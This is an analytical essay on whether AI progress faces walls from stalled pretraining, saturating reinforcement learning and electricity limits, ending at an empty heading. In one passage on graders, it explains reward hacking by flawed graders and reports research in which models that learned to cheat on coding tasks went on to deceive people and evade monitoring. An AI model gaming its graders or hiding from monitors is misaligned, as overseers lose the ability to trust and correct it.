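Pretraining progress at OpenAI did pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's perplexity graph as nearly flat for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and falling from GPT-5.3 onwards. He concludes that, with GPT-4.5 as the exception, almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

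METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data points. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

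The comparison makes 2026 look more unusual than it was, because a single line through 2022 to early 2026 averages a steep fall in loss with a long flat stretch. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released at most a year apart. The pace in 2026 is therefore at most twice the pace in 2022, and the slower years between look like the exception.

Anthropic's curve has no pause of that length. Three Claude Sonnet models in a row, from June 2024 to February 2025, had a loss of 0.279, which may mean only that they shared a pretrained base. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to the last of these three, by about 0.025 a year from then until April 2026, and by about 0.043 a year between April and the unreleased model of November. METR finds this acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026.

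### Better models from runs of the same size

According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer. Grok 4, the largest known training run, took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2025.

Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. If a new method makes each operation worth *k* old ones, the loss in the scaling law becomes *E* + *A*·(*kC*)<sup>−*a*</sup>, so a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the loss as much as ten times the compute. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run. He also says that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement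 learning all use it.

This evidence counts partly against both sides of the 2024 argument. Pretraining evidently still produces gains, since both companies' losses have fallen. But at Anthropic at least, much of the gain came without the ever larger training runs that people usually mean by scaling. The Claude models are therefore evidence for the 2024 claim that simply making the next run ten times as large was no longer the best use of money. They don't show that a larger run would have failed, because a company that improves its methods can still use them on a bigger cluster.

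### How far to trust the curves

OpenAI measured its losses on code from its own codebase. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code than older ones, so the loss on code may have fallen faster than the loss on text in general. This objection is serious, because Raschka names the share of code in the training mix as one of the boring details that developers still adjust for gains, and raising that share would lower the loss on code more than the loss on other text.

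Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the objection on 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. He measured each base model's loss on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and his results were similar whichever one he used to predict capability. This makes it less likely that code alone explains OpenAI's curve, but Ivanov's models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and none of them is OpenAI's. OpenAI's test may also not be neutral, because the company writes most of its code with its own models. If the test set contains such code, newer models could predict it more easily because similar models wrote it.

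The change of *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, casts more doubt on the flat stretch than on the fall. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o used another, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer splits a file into 950 tokens instead of 1,000. A model that predicts the file as well as before has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its average loss rises by 5%, from 0.91 to 0.96. The change could therefore hide a real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, whose loss was 0.904. But GPT-4o and o3 presumably used the same tokenizer, so the change couldn't hide an improvement between them, and their losses differ by only 0.002.

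OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be. Even a small set can detect a large fall in loss. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2, then 10,000 independent tokens give the average a standard error of 0.02. (Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so a real test would need more.) An error of that size could easily explain the small movements between 2023 and 2025, but not a fall of 0.14.

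The missing compute axis is a bigger problem, because without it nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the scaling law broke. Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. The table below gives two invented pairs of constants whose curves both pass through GPT-4's loss of 0.91.

| | *a* = 0.05, *E* = 0.6 | *a* = 0.15, *E* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with ten times GPT-4's compute | 0.876 | 0.79 |
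| GPT-4.5's actual loss | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| Compute needed for GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, with GPT-4's methods | about 500,000 times GPT-4's | about 20 times GPT-4's |

By the figures in the left-hand column, GPT-4.5 performed exactly as well as its compute predicted. But even if GPT-6.2 Astra used as much compute as Grok 4, about 25 times GPT-4's, better methods and data would have to account for a further 20,000-fold gain in under four years. By the figures in the right-hand column, GPT-4.5 performed far worse than its compute predicted, but a training run about the size of Grok 4's is enough to explain Astra's performance without better methods.

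The truth is probably between the two, since a 20,000-fold gain is hard to believe and developers certainly improved their methods. In that case, GPT-4.5 did underperform somewhat, and the people who leaked their disappointment in 2024 had noticed a real shortfall. But if Ord is right about code, part of the later fall is only apparent, and the left-hand column becomes easier to believe.

### What caused the pause

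The reports of November 2024 were right about OpenAI. Its pretraining had barely improved since GPT-4, and apart from GPT-4.5 it barely improved for another year. They were wrong to treat this as the condition of the whole field. A true ceiling, or a broken law, should have stopped every laboratory at about the same loss. Yet Anthropic's loss continued to fall, and in November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini team, credited better pretraining for part of a jump from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 that he called as big as any the team had seen. (He didn't publish a loss either.)

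The commenter gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. The timing fits, since a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition, arrived around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, only that any alternative should have to improve on it.

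Patel and Han list some of the many ways training can fail as models and clusters grow: gradients (the signals that adjust the parameters) explode or vanish, memory and bandwidth run out, and training becomes impossibly slow. A scaling law fitted to small runs that worked does not account for these problems.

OpenAI's curve may also have a flat stretch partly because several of the models on it were not attempts to scale pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, 0.904, as one would expect if they shared a pretrained base. A company getting large gains from reinforcement learning has less reason to spend heavily on a new base.

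The shortage of text, which The Information and Sutskever both blamed, is harder to rule out. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* recounts that OpenAI's team thought learning more from limited new data would be the key to further progress. Perhaps data did hold GPT-4.5 back, and OpenAI then found better text or learned to make it. But the loss later fell even though the internet in 2026 was much the same as in 2024, which rules out Sutskever's stronger claim that having only one internet would end pretraining.

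### Will 2027 be faster still?

Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. AI itself would contribute to those discoveries (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). He also expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761 in November 2026. If the loss of OpenAI's released models keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it should reach 0.70 in roughly the spring of 2027 and 0.68 around the end of May. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, it would reach 0.70 in roughly the summer of 2029 and 0.68 around the middle of 2030.

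Ramez Naam makes the sceptical case. In a 2014 essay he argued that designing a more intelligent mind probably gets harder faster than the designer gets more capable, so AI that improves AI would bring steady progress rather than an explosion. He later found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew more slowly than METR's trend. During those months, OpenAI's loss was falling at its fastest rate on record. If better pretraining hasn't yet made AI much better at research, it is a weak reason to expect AI to speed up pretraining.

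Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation, which Techkoll describes, is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that OpenAI's models have relied on this skill and on pretraining to different degrees over time. So the years of flat loss were also years of rapid progress in reasoning. When Epoch AI split its data into reasoning and non-reasoning models, the trend was two to three times as steep for the reasoning models as for the others.

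Pachocki and Naam could look at the same curve and disagree widely, depending on which of the two sets of constants in the table above they used. Lowering the loss from 0.761 to 0.70 would take another 14,000-fold gain in compute and methods combined under the left-hand pair, but only a sixfold gain under the right-hand pair, which is little more than the recent yearly growth in training compute. Pachocki's forecast seems extravagant in the first case and plausible in the second. The fall in 2026 favours him for now, because OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, is already almost halfway to 0.70. Naam's evidence is thin, but it concerns what AI adds to real work, which a loss on held-out code can't measure.

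A flat curve in 2027 wouldn't settle the argument, since developers may slow down on purpose. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. And if companies adopt Pachocki's limits, developers might want a high loss. Kaplan warns that they could easily arrange one, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, and would give up little by doing so because customers never see the loss. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which may still be brilliant even though its loss is infinite on any text that contains one.

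### Scoring the claim

The 2024 version of the claim gets a partial pass for both mechanism and scope. On mechanism, a shortage of good text was a plausible cause, but the reports relied on the impressions of unnamed employees and gave no loss or data figures that anyone could check. On scope, Sutskever spoke only about pretraining, while much of the coverage described a slowdown in AI generally, two months after o1 had introduced another way to improve models.

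The claim fails on timing because nobody said how long the plateau would last, so people could cite it as confirmed in 2025 and as refuted in 2026. It gets another partial pass on deployment economics, because The Information reported that Orion would cost more to run but didn't address what customers would pay. GPT-4.5's short life indicated the answer for only one model at one price.

The claim's closest past match is Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, which gave sound proofs about one-layer networks but guessed wrongly about deeper ones. In 2024 the mathematics of diminishing returns was equally sound, but inferring the end of pretraining from it was again a guess. Researchers turned to other work in both cases, but the slump in neural-network research lasted more than a decade, while OpenAI's pause lasted less than three years and its competitors never stopped.

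Anyone who makes the claim today has to explain why both published curves are still falling. The claim could still be true in economic terms, because the next tenfold increase in compute could cost more than it earns. Pesenti argued this in 2019 without estimating what the better model would be worth, and anyone repeating the argument now would need that estimate.

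## The claim that reinforcement learning will saturate

OpenAI's models kept improving while its pretraining stood still, largely because the company scaled reinforcement learning (RL) instead. The third wall claim is that the gains from RL will level off too.

In GRPO, the RL method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, the model writes several answers to the same question, as SemiAnalysis explains. Suppose it writes eight and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

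People give three arguments for the claim that reinforcement learning (RL) will saturate. The budget argument is that RL compute has grown so fast only because it started small. The information argument is that a model learns very little from each grade relative to the compute needed to get it. The base-model argument is that RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do after pretraining. More chips would help if the compute budget is the limit, but they wouldn't help much if the pretrained model is.

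### RL compute catches up with the rest of training

In May 2025 Epoch AI asked how far reasoning models, which learn through RL to work through long chains of steps, could scale. OpenAI had shown a chart on which o3 took ten times the training compute of o1, a model four months older. The chart almost certainly counted only RL compute, because it showed an early version of o1 scoring about 25% on the AIME mathematics contest with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little total training could hardly have done that.

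Developers could afford such jumps because RL was a small part of the bill. DeepSeek spent about 6×10<sup>23</sup> operations on RL for R1, or roughly $1 million, which was about 20% of the pretraining compute of R1's base model but only 0.6% of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that the largest training runs then took. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute for RL, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01%. (Both had first studied reasoning written by other models, which left less for RL to do.)

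Suppose a developer devotes 1% of its training compute to RL, multiplies the RL part tenfold every five months and multiplies the total fourfold a year. RL then grows by a factor of 10<sup>1/5</sup>, or 1.58, each month, and the total by 4<sup>1/12</sup>, or 1.12. RL gains on the total by a factor of 1.41 a month, so it makes up the hundredfold difference after

ln(100) / ln(1.41) ≈ 13 months.

At that point RL would take up the whole budget, having overtaken the rest of training about two months earlier. Its growth would then have to fall from about 250-fold a year towards fourfold. A smaller starting share would delay this only modestly, since a developer who began at 0.1% would get there less than seven months later.

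RL reaches parity with pretraining a little sooner in spending than in operations. RL spends much of its time generating text, which keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes that RL runs at 5% to 20% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. If each RL operation costs twice as much as a pretraining operation, RL accounts for half the spending once it makes up a third of the operations, which happens after about ten months in this example.

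Epoch forecast that RL would catch up "perhaps within a year", and probably by 2026 if it grew tenfold every three to five months from about R1's level. At that rate, counting from R1's release in January 2025, RL would catch up between September 2025 and April 2026. Epoch added that progress in reasoning models might slow down afterwards.

There is little public evidence about this date. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. A month later, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, which was about five months older. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026), also of SemiAnalysis, wrote that the laboratories were concentrating on scaling RL and that it was producing major gains. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat*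 (2026), published that May, reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more compute on RL for its model Composer 1.5 than on pretraining the base model. But Digital Applied is a marketing firm, and we can't infer what OpenAI or Google did from one specialised coding model.

Simple arithmetic settles more than these reports do. If RL compute had kept growing tenfold every five months from R1's level, it would have reached about 2×10<sup>28</sup> operations by December 2026, nearly 50 times what Grok 4, the largest known training run, used for everything. So the growth must have slowed. Anthropic gives a second check. Most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification that this figure includes RL. The RL stage of those models therefore used less than 170 times R1's compute, where the old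 growth rate would have allowed tens of thousands of times. (Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.)

Companies can't avoid this limit for long, because they also need their chips for everything besides RL. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that total compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

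Epoch's warning that progress would slow has held up less well. On its capabilities index, o1 scored 142.7 and o3 147.1, a gain of 4.4 points for ten times the RL compute. At that rate, RL compute growing fourfold a year would add about 2.6 points a year. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If RL compute had been the main cause of that rise, its slower growth should have produced an obvious slowdown. Instead, METR's time horizons were doubling faster by the end of 2026 than before.

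Pretraining may have hidden the slowdown in RL. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, so RL can't explain all the progress that followed. Some developers may also have adopted RL later than others. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist opened in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why the later change shouldn't be the same RL speed-up, a year late. If it is, part of 2026's fast progress came from a step that a company can take only once, and the budget argument may still be right about what comes next.

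### How little a grade teaches

Toby Ord's objection to RL starts from how much a model learns from each operation. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a model learns a little from every token of text in pretraining. In RL, it may write thousands of tokens before it learns anything.

By a rough calculation, 10,000 tokens of text like that in OpenAI's test carry about 13,000 bits of information, because GPT-4's loss of 0.91 on the test is equivalent to 1.3 bits per token. If a model instead writes 10,000 tokens and a grader marks the result right or wrong, the mark carries at most one bit, and that much only if the model succeeds half the time. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, the mark carries 0.08 bits on average.

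This means RL needs a lot of compute, but it doesn't show that RL will saturate. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same information, its curve on a logarithmic chart would lie further to the right but rise just as steeply. For returns to shrink faster than in pretraining, each operation has to yield less information as training goes on. That could happen because models learn to write longer answers. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, and ten times the information takes a hundred times the compute.

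In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published benchmark results to measure how quickly performance rises with RL compute. To match the gain from 100 times the inference compute, a developer typically needs 10,000 times the RL compute. On a rougher estimate, a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 might take a million times the RL compute.

Such increases are practical only at the beginning. Suppose RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute. Multiplying it by 100 makes it equal to pretraining compute but only doubles total training compute. Multiplying it by 100 again makes the total 50 times as large, which would take nearly three years if training compute grew fourfold a year. Ord concludes that the largest RL gains are nearly over, and that most further progress along this path will have to come from models that write more reasoning tokens each time someone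 uses them.

Epoch AI agrees that for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, more inference compute often seems cheaper than more RL. But it objects that there is little data on how RL scales, that methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, and that the price of a given level of capability falls quickly. It also argues that RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute.

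The objection about efficiency seems right to me. Ord's exchange rate comes from one company's models in the first months of a new method. That method began with o1, which did far better than GPT-4o on science and mathematics questions without a large increase in training compute, as Epoch AI notes, because OpenAI had found a better way to train. The Claude models of 2026 are further evidence. At Ord's rate, using 170 times R1's RL compute would improve a model only as much as using about 13 times the inference compute. If models improved by much more than that, most of the improvement came from something other than the amount of RL compute. Ord could therefore be right about how slowly performance rises with RL compute, and the field could still keep its pace.

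### Curves that level off by design

Ord had to read the slope off a few published charts. In late 2025, Khatri and colleagues made a more systematic attempt in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours for RL experiments. They set aside 1,000 problems of the same kind as the training problems. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each of these problems 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on a curve.

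For pretraining, researchers usually fit a power law. Khatri and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve fitted RL results more reliably:

*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>),

where *R* is the pass rate after *C* units of RL compute and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

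The formula separates two kinds of improvement. A change to the training method can raise *A*, so that the model ends up better, or it can change *B* and *C*<sub>mid</sub>, so that the model reaches the same performance sooner. In a short experiment, one method may be ahead even though another has a higher ceiling.

Any pass rate on a fixed set of problems has to level off, since it can't exceed 100%, so the measured ceiling doesn't prove that RL saturates. That ceiling also applies only to one model, one training method and one set of problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. When one curve levels off, a developer can start a new one with a better base model or harder problems.

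The ceiling is also hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, far beyond what most researchers can afford. Several groups have therefore used a simpler formula in which the pass rate rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by ten. Both formulas fit the data with an average R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Predictions up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning.

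A prediction that holds up to twice the compute isn't enough to distinguish the two formulas. For example, suppose an S-curve starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours (with *B* = 1). Between 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours, it nearly matches a straight line on a logarithmic scale that passes through the halfway point with the same slope.

| GPU-hours of RL | Pass rate on the S-curve | Pass rate on the straight line |
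|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 86.1% |

At 20,000 GPU-hours the difference is 0.2 points, well within the noise of an ordinary experiment. At a million GPU-hours, one developer has a model that has almost stopped improving, while the other has a much better one. The straight line must eventually fail too, because it passes 100% at about four million GPU-hours.

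### Can RL teach a model anything new?

The most radical reason to expect saturation is that RL adds no new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving pretrained models more attempts at each problem.

Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. Suppose a pretrained model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any given attempt. With one attempt at each, it solves about 10, but with 128 it will almost certainly solve them all. Suppose that after RL, the model always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 60%, while its pass@128 has dropped from about 100% to 60%. The pretrained model has the higher expected score once *k* reaches nine.

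Yue and colleagues found this pattern in almost all their tests. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama with 8 billion) to versions that other groups had trained by RL on school and competition mathematics. On six mathematics benchmarks, the RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On one of these benchmarks, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Two RL models known for strong results on the AIME began nearly 30% ahead of their base models but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. Tests of programming and of reasoning about pictures gave similar results.

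They also tracked a training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the RL model could solve.

A model that tries a thousand times may hit on the right number by accident, so Yue and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard questions it had answered correctly, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL model. Guessing is also nearly impossible in programming, where an answer has to pass every test. The RL models might also have trailed simply because their answers are less varied. Raising the randomness of their output to match the base model's helped a little, but the base model stayed ahead.

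By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the written reasoning of R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. This helps small developers, but the leading ones have no stronger model to distill from. If RL can't go beyond the base model, new abilities at the frontier have to come from pretraining.

Yue and colleagues limited their claim to "current" methods and left open whether more RL could eventually overtake the base model. When they increased the number of answers per question from 8 to 32 during training, pass@k improved slightly, so the limit may not be fixed. They tested only models that were small by commercial standards, on problems that took a single answer with no tools or feedback along the way.

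*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that RL can go beyond the base model if the model meets its problems in a suitable order. Order should matter because a model learns nothing from a problem if it fails every attempt. If it has one chance in 10,000 of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, it will almost always fail all eight. But if practice on easier problems first raises its chance to one in ten, it will succeed at least once in eight attempts more than half the time, and can then learn from the problem.

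The length of the task matters even more. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It finishes the whole job about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts give it only a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model finishes the job 36% of the time. By Yue and colleagues' reasoning, RL has added nothing, since the base model could already do every step, but the ability is new to anyone who wants the whole job done. This is probably why Yue and colleagues disagree with Epoch AI about whether RL enables new tasks.

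So the base-model argument is strongest for short problems, where it is practical to make hundreds of attempts and there is a way to pick out the right one. But most of the recent gains that people care about are in long tasks. A limit set by the base model would also rise, because developers keep pretraining better base models.

### Better models at the same loss

All three arguments predict that progress from RL will fade, and the published loss figures can help examine this. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. If two models have about the same loss and one is much more capable, something after pretraining made the difference.

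*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives GPT-4o, o1 and o3 scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, with almost the same loss for all three. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's biggest pretraining effort of the period, scored 10 points above GPT-4o, while the company's work after pretraining took o3 22 points above it. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) reports that scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three Claude Sonnet models with almost the same loss.

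Two steps are too few to establish a trend, though the gains from GPT-4o to o1 and from o1 to o3 look like saturation. The first gain was 15.5 points and the second only 6.5, even though o3 used ten times the RL compute. The gain per month also fell, from about 2.2 points over seven months to 1.6 over four. But the first step took OpenAI from no reasoning training to some, which can happen only once.

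Ivanov made a broader estimate from the 19 open-weight models also used to check OpenAI's loss curve. They came out over 18 months and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's capabilities index from its base model's loss and its release date, and it accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At the same loss, a model released a year later scores 6.9 points higher. The overall frontier of open-weight models rose by 13.3 points a year, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

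Release date in this formula stands for everything that changed over time apart from the loss, so the result doesn't show that RL supplies half of all progress. Over the same 18 months, developers gave their models more RL, let them write longer answers and trained them on better examples. Some of those examples came from stronger models: Llama-Nemotron was trained on R1's reasoning, and Phi-4-reasoning on o3-mini's. If the strongest closed models stalled, the open-weight models might therefore stall only later. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models.

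The OpenAI scores have the same weakness. Lorica plausibly credits much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL, but o3 also uses far more inference compute, because it writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. RL trained o3 to use that reasoning well, and without the extra tokens the training would have achieved little. Removing either one would remove most of the gain, so no division of the credit between them is correct.

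An experiment could separate them fairly easily. A developer would train copies of one base model with different amounts of RL on the same problems, then test them all with the same limit on answer length. Khatri and colleagues' experiments come closest, but they tested models on problems like those in the training set. Nobody has published such a comparison for a frontier model on a broad set of tasks.

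### Work that no program can mark

If the gains from reinforcement learning stayed within mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, it could saturate for most of the economy while still breaking records in those two fields.

A poor grader does more harm on hard tasks than on easy ones. Suppose a grader accepts every good answer and mistakenly accepts 5% of the bad ones. If half of a model's attempts are good, only about 5% of the rewarded attempts are bad. If one attempt in a hundred is good, 83% of the rewarded attempts are bad, so training mostly strengthens whatever fooled the grader, and the scores keep rising without the work improving.

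This already happens with graders that are supposed to be reliable. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has several thousand RL *environments*, which combine practice tasks with a grader, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. 极客慢生活 describes Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and avoid monitoring in situations they had not been trained for.

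Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI is more hopeful. In a podcast interview from the spring of 2026 (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, transcribed by The Transcript Desk), the host asked whether medicine, law and finance would see gains like those in programming. Pachocki said he definitely expected them to. He argued that vague tasks and long tasks are difficult for the same reason. If a mathematics problem takes a year, the final answer may be easy to check, but what to do on the first day is an open-ended question. A model that learns to judge partial progress on long problems should therefore get better at vague ones too. He added that pretraining itself gives models some idea of what good unfinished work looks like.

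He mentioned "very encouraging signs" but gave no figures. The host suggested that RL still seemed to improve models at one chosen thing at a time, and Pachocki didn't really dispute this. He talked about how hard it is to connect models to the real world, where a medical research model might have to run experiments and learn from them. More chips won't speed up an experiment that has to wait for patients to recover.

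SemiAnalysis gives one example of skill transferring to a new task. After RL, models became good at working out where a photograph was taken, which nobody had explicitly trained them to do. But that task has a right answer, so the example is only weak evidence about tasks that are hard to grade.

The results on ordinary office work are mixed. The best average score in Epoch AI's tests on its staff's tasks rose quickly, but METR found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. The rise at Epoch can't be attributed to RL, since the newer models differed in other ways too. On present evidence, models are improving at work that is hard to grade, but more slowly and less evenly than at mathematics, and pretraining may account for most of the improvement.

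### Scoring the claim

| Argument | Named mechanism | Scope | Timing | Deployment economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute outgrows the budget (Epoch AI) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Partial pass |
| A grade carries too little information (Ord) | Pass | Partial pass | Fail | Partial pass |
| RL can't go beyond the base model (Yue and colleagues) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Epoch AI's forecast specified a quantity and a date, and it covered only reasoning models. Epoch estimated what RL had cost but not how much revenue the results would bring in. Its date was about right, as far as anyone can check. RL compute can't have kept growing at its early rate, and at least one developer reportedly spent more on RL than on pretraining within the year. The slower progress that Epoch thought might follow hasn't appeared.

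Ord also gave a measurable cause, the rate at which RL compute substitutes for inference compute. He drew a conclusion about the whole RL approach from one company's models, and the only date he gave was "soon". He saw that the cost would move to users, which most forecasts leave out, but he didn't estimate how much they would pay.

Yue and colleagues made no forecast, so their low marks on timing and economics are not a criticism. They limited their claims to what they had tested. The popular version, that RL can never create an ability and AI progress must therefore end, would fail on scope because it applies results from short problems and small models to every future method.

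As a whole, the claim most resembles the 2020 forecast by Thompson and colleagues. They too measured a steep relation between compute and results, extrapolated it assuming the methods of the time, and concluded that progress would soon cost too much. Their estimate fell a hundredfold in two years. Ord's 10,000-to-100 ratio could also fall if developers keep finding better ways to train. The budget argument is closer to the one Pesenti made in 2019, though Epoch AI didn't repeat Pesenti's mistake of treating a limit on growth as a limit on size.

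## The claim that electricity will stop the growth of AI

If Ord is right that more progress will come from models that reason for longer, each question will keep more chips busy, which will take more electricity. The fourth claim of a wall is that power plants and grids can't expand fast enough to supply those chips. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) says the real bottleneck is the power grid, not the supply of AI chips.

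### From chips to gigawatts

The power that a data centre needs is

*P* = *N* × *w* × *o*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *w* is the power each chip uses and *o* is the overhead for the rest of the server, for cooling and for electrical losses. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, uses up to 700 watts. Suppose the other parts of the server add half as much again, and cooling and losses add a fifth to that. The overhead is then 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8. Each chip needs 1,260 watts in all, and 100,000 chips need 126 megawatts.

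Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100 equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts. Multiplying by 1.8 to account for overhead gives at least 18 gigawatts.

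The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026. Demand for electricity grows more slowly, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study of what might limit training, puts that improvement at 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. If both trends continue, the electricity needed to run each year's new chips grows 1.95-fold a year (2.5/1.28). Over three years, sales of computing power would rise almost 16-fold and the electricity needed to run the new chips would rise 7.5-fold.

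A doubling every year is still very fast for an electricity system, but the useful work that AI does has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Dividing 2.6 by the 1.28-fold gain in computing per watt suggests that the power needed roughly doubled, so each watt supported about 2.3 times as much agent work as a year before.

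### Two forecasts that don't fit together

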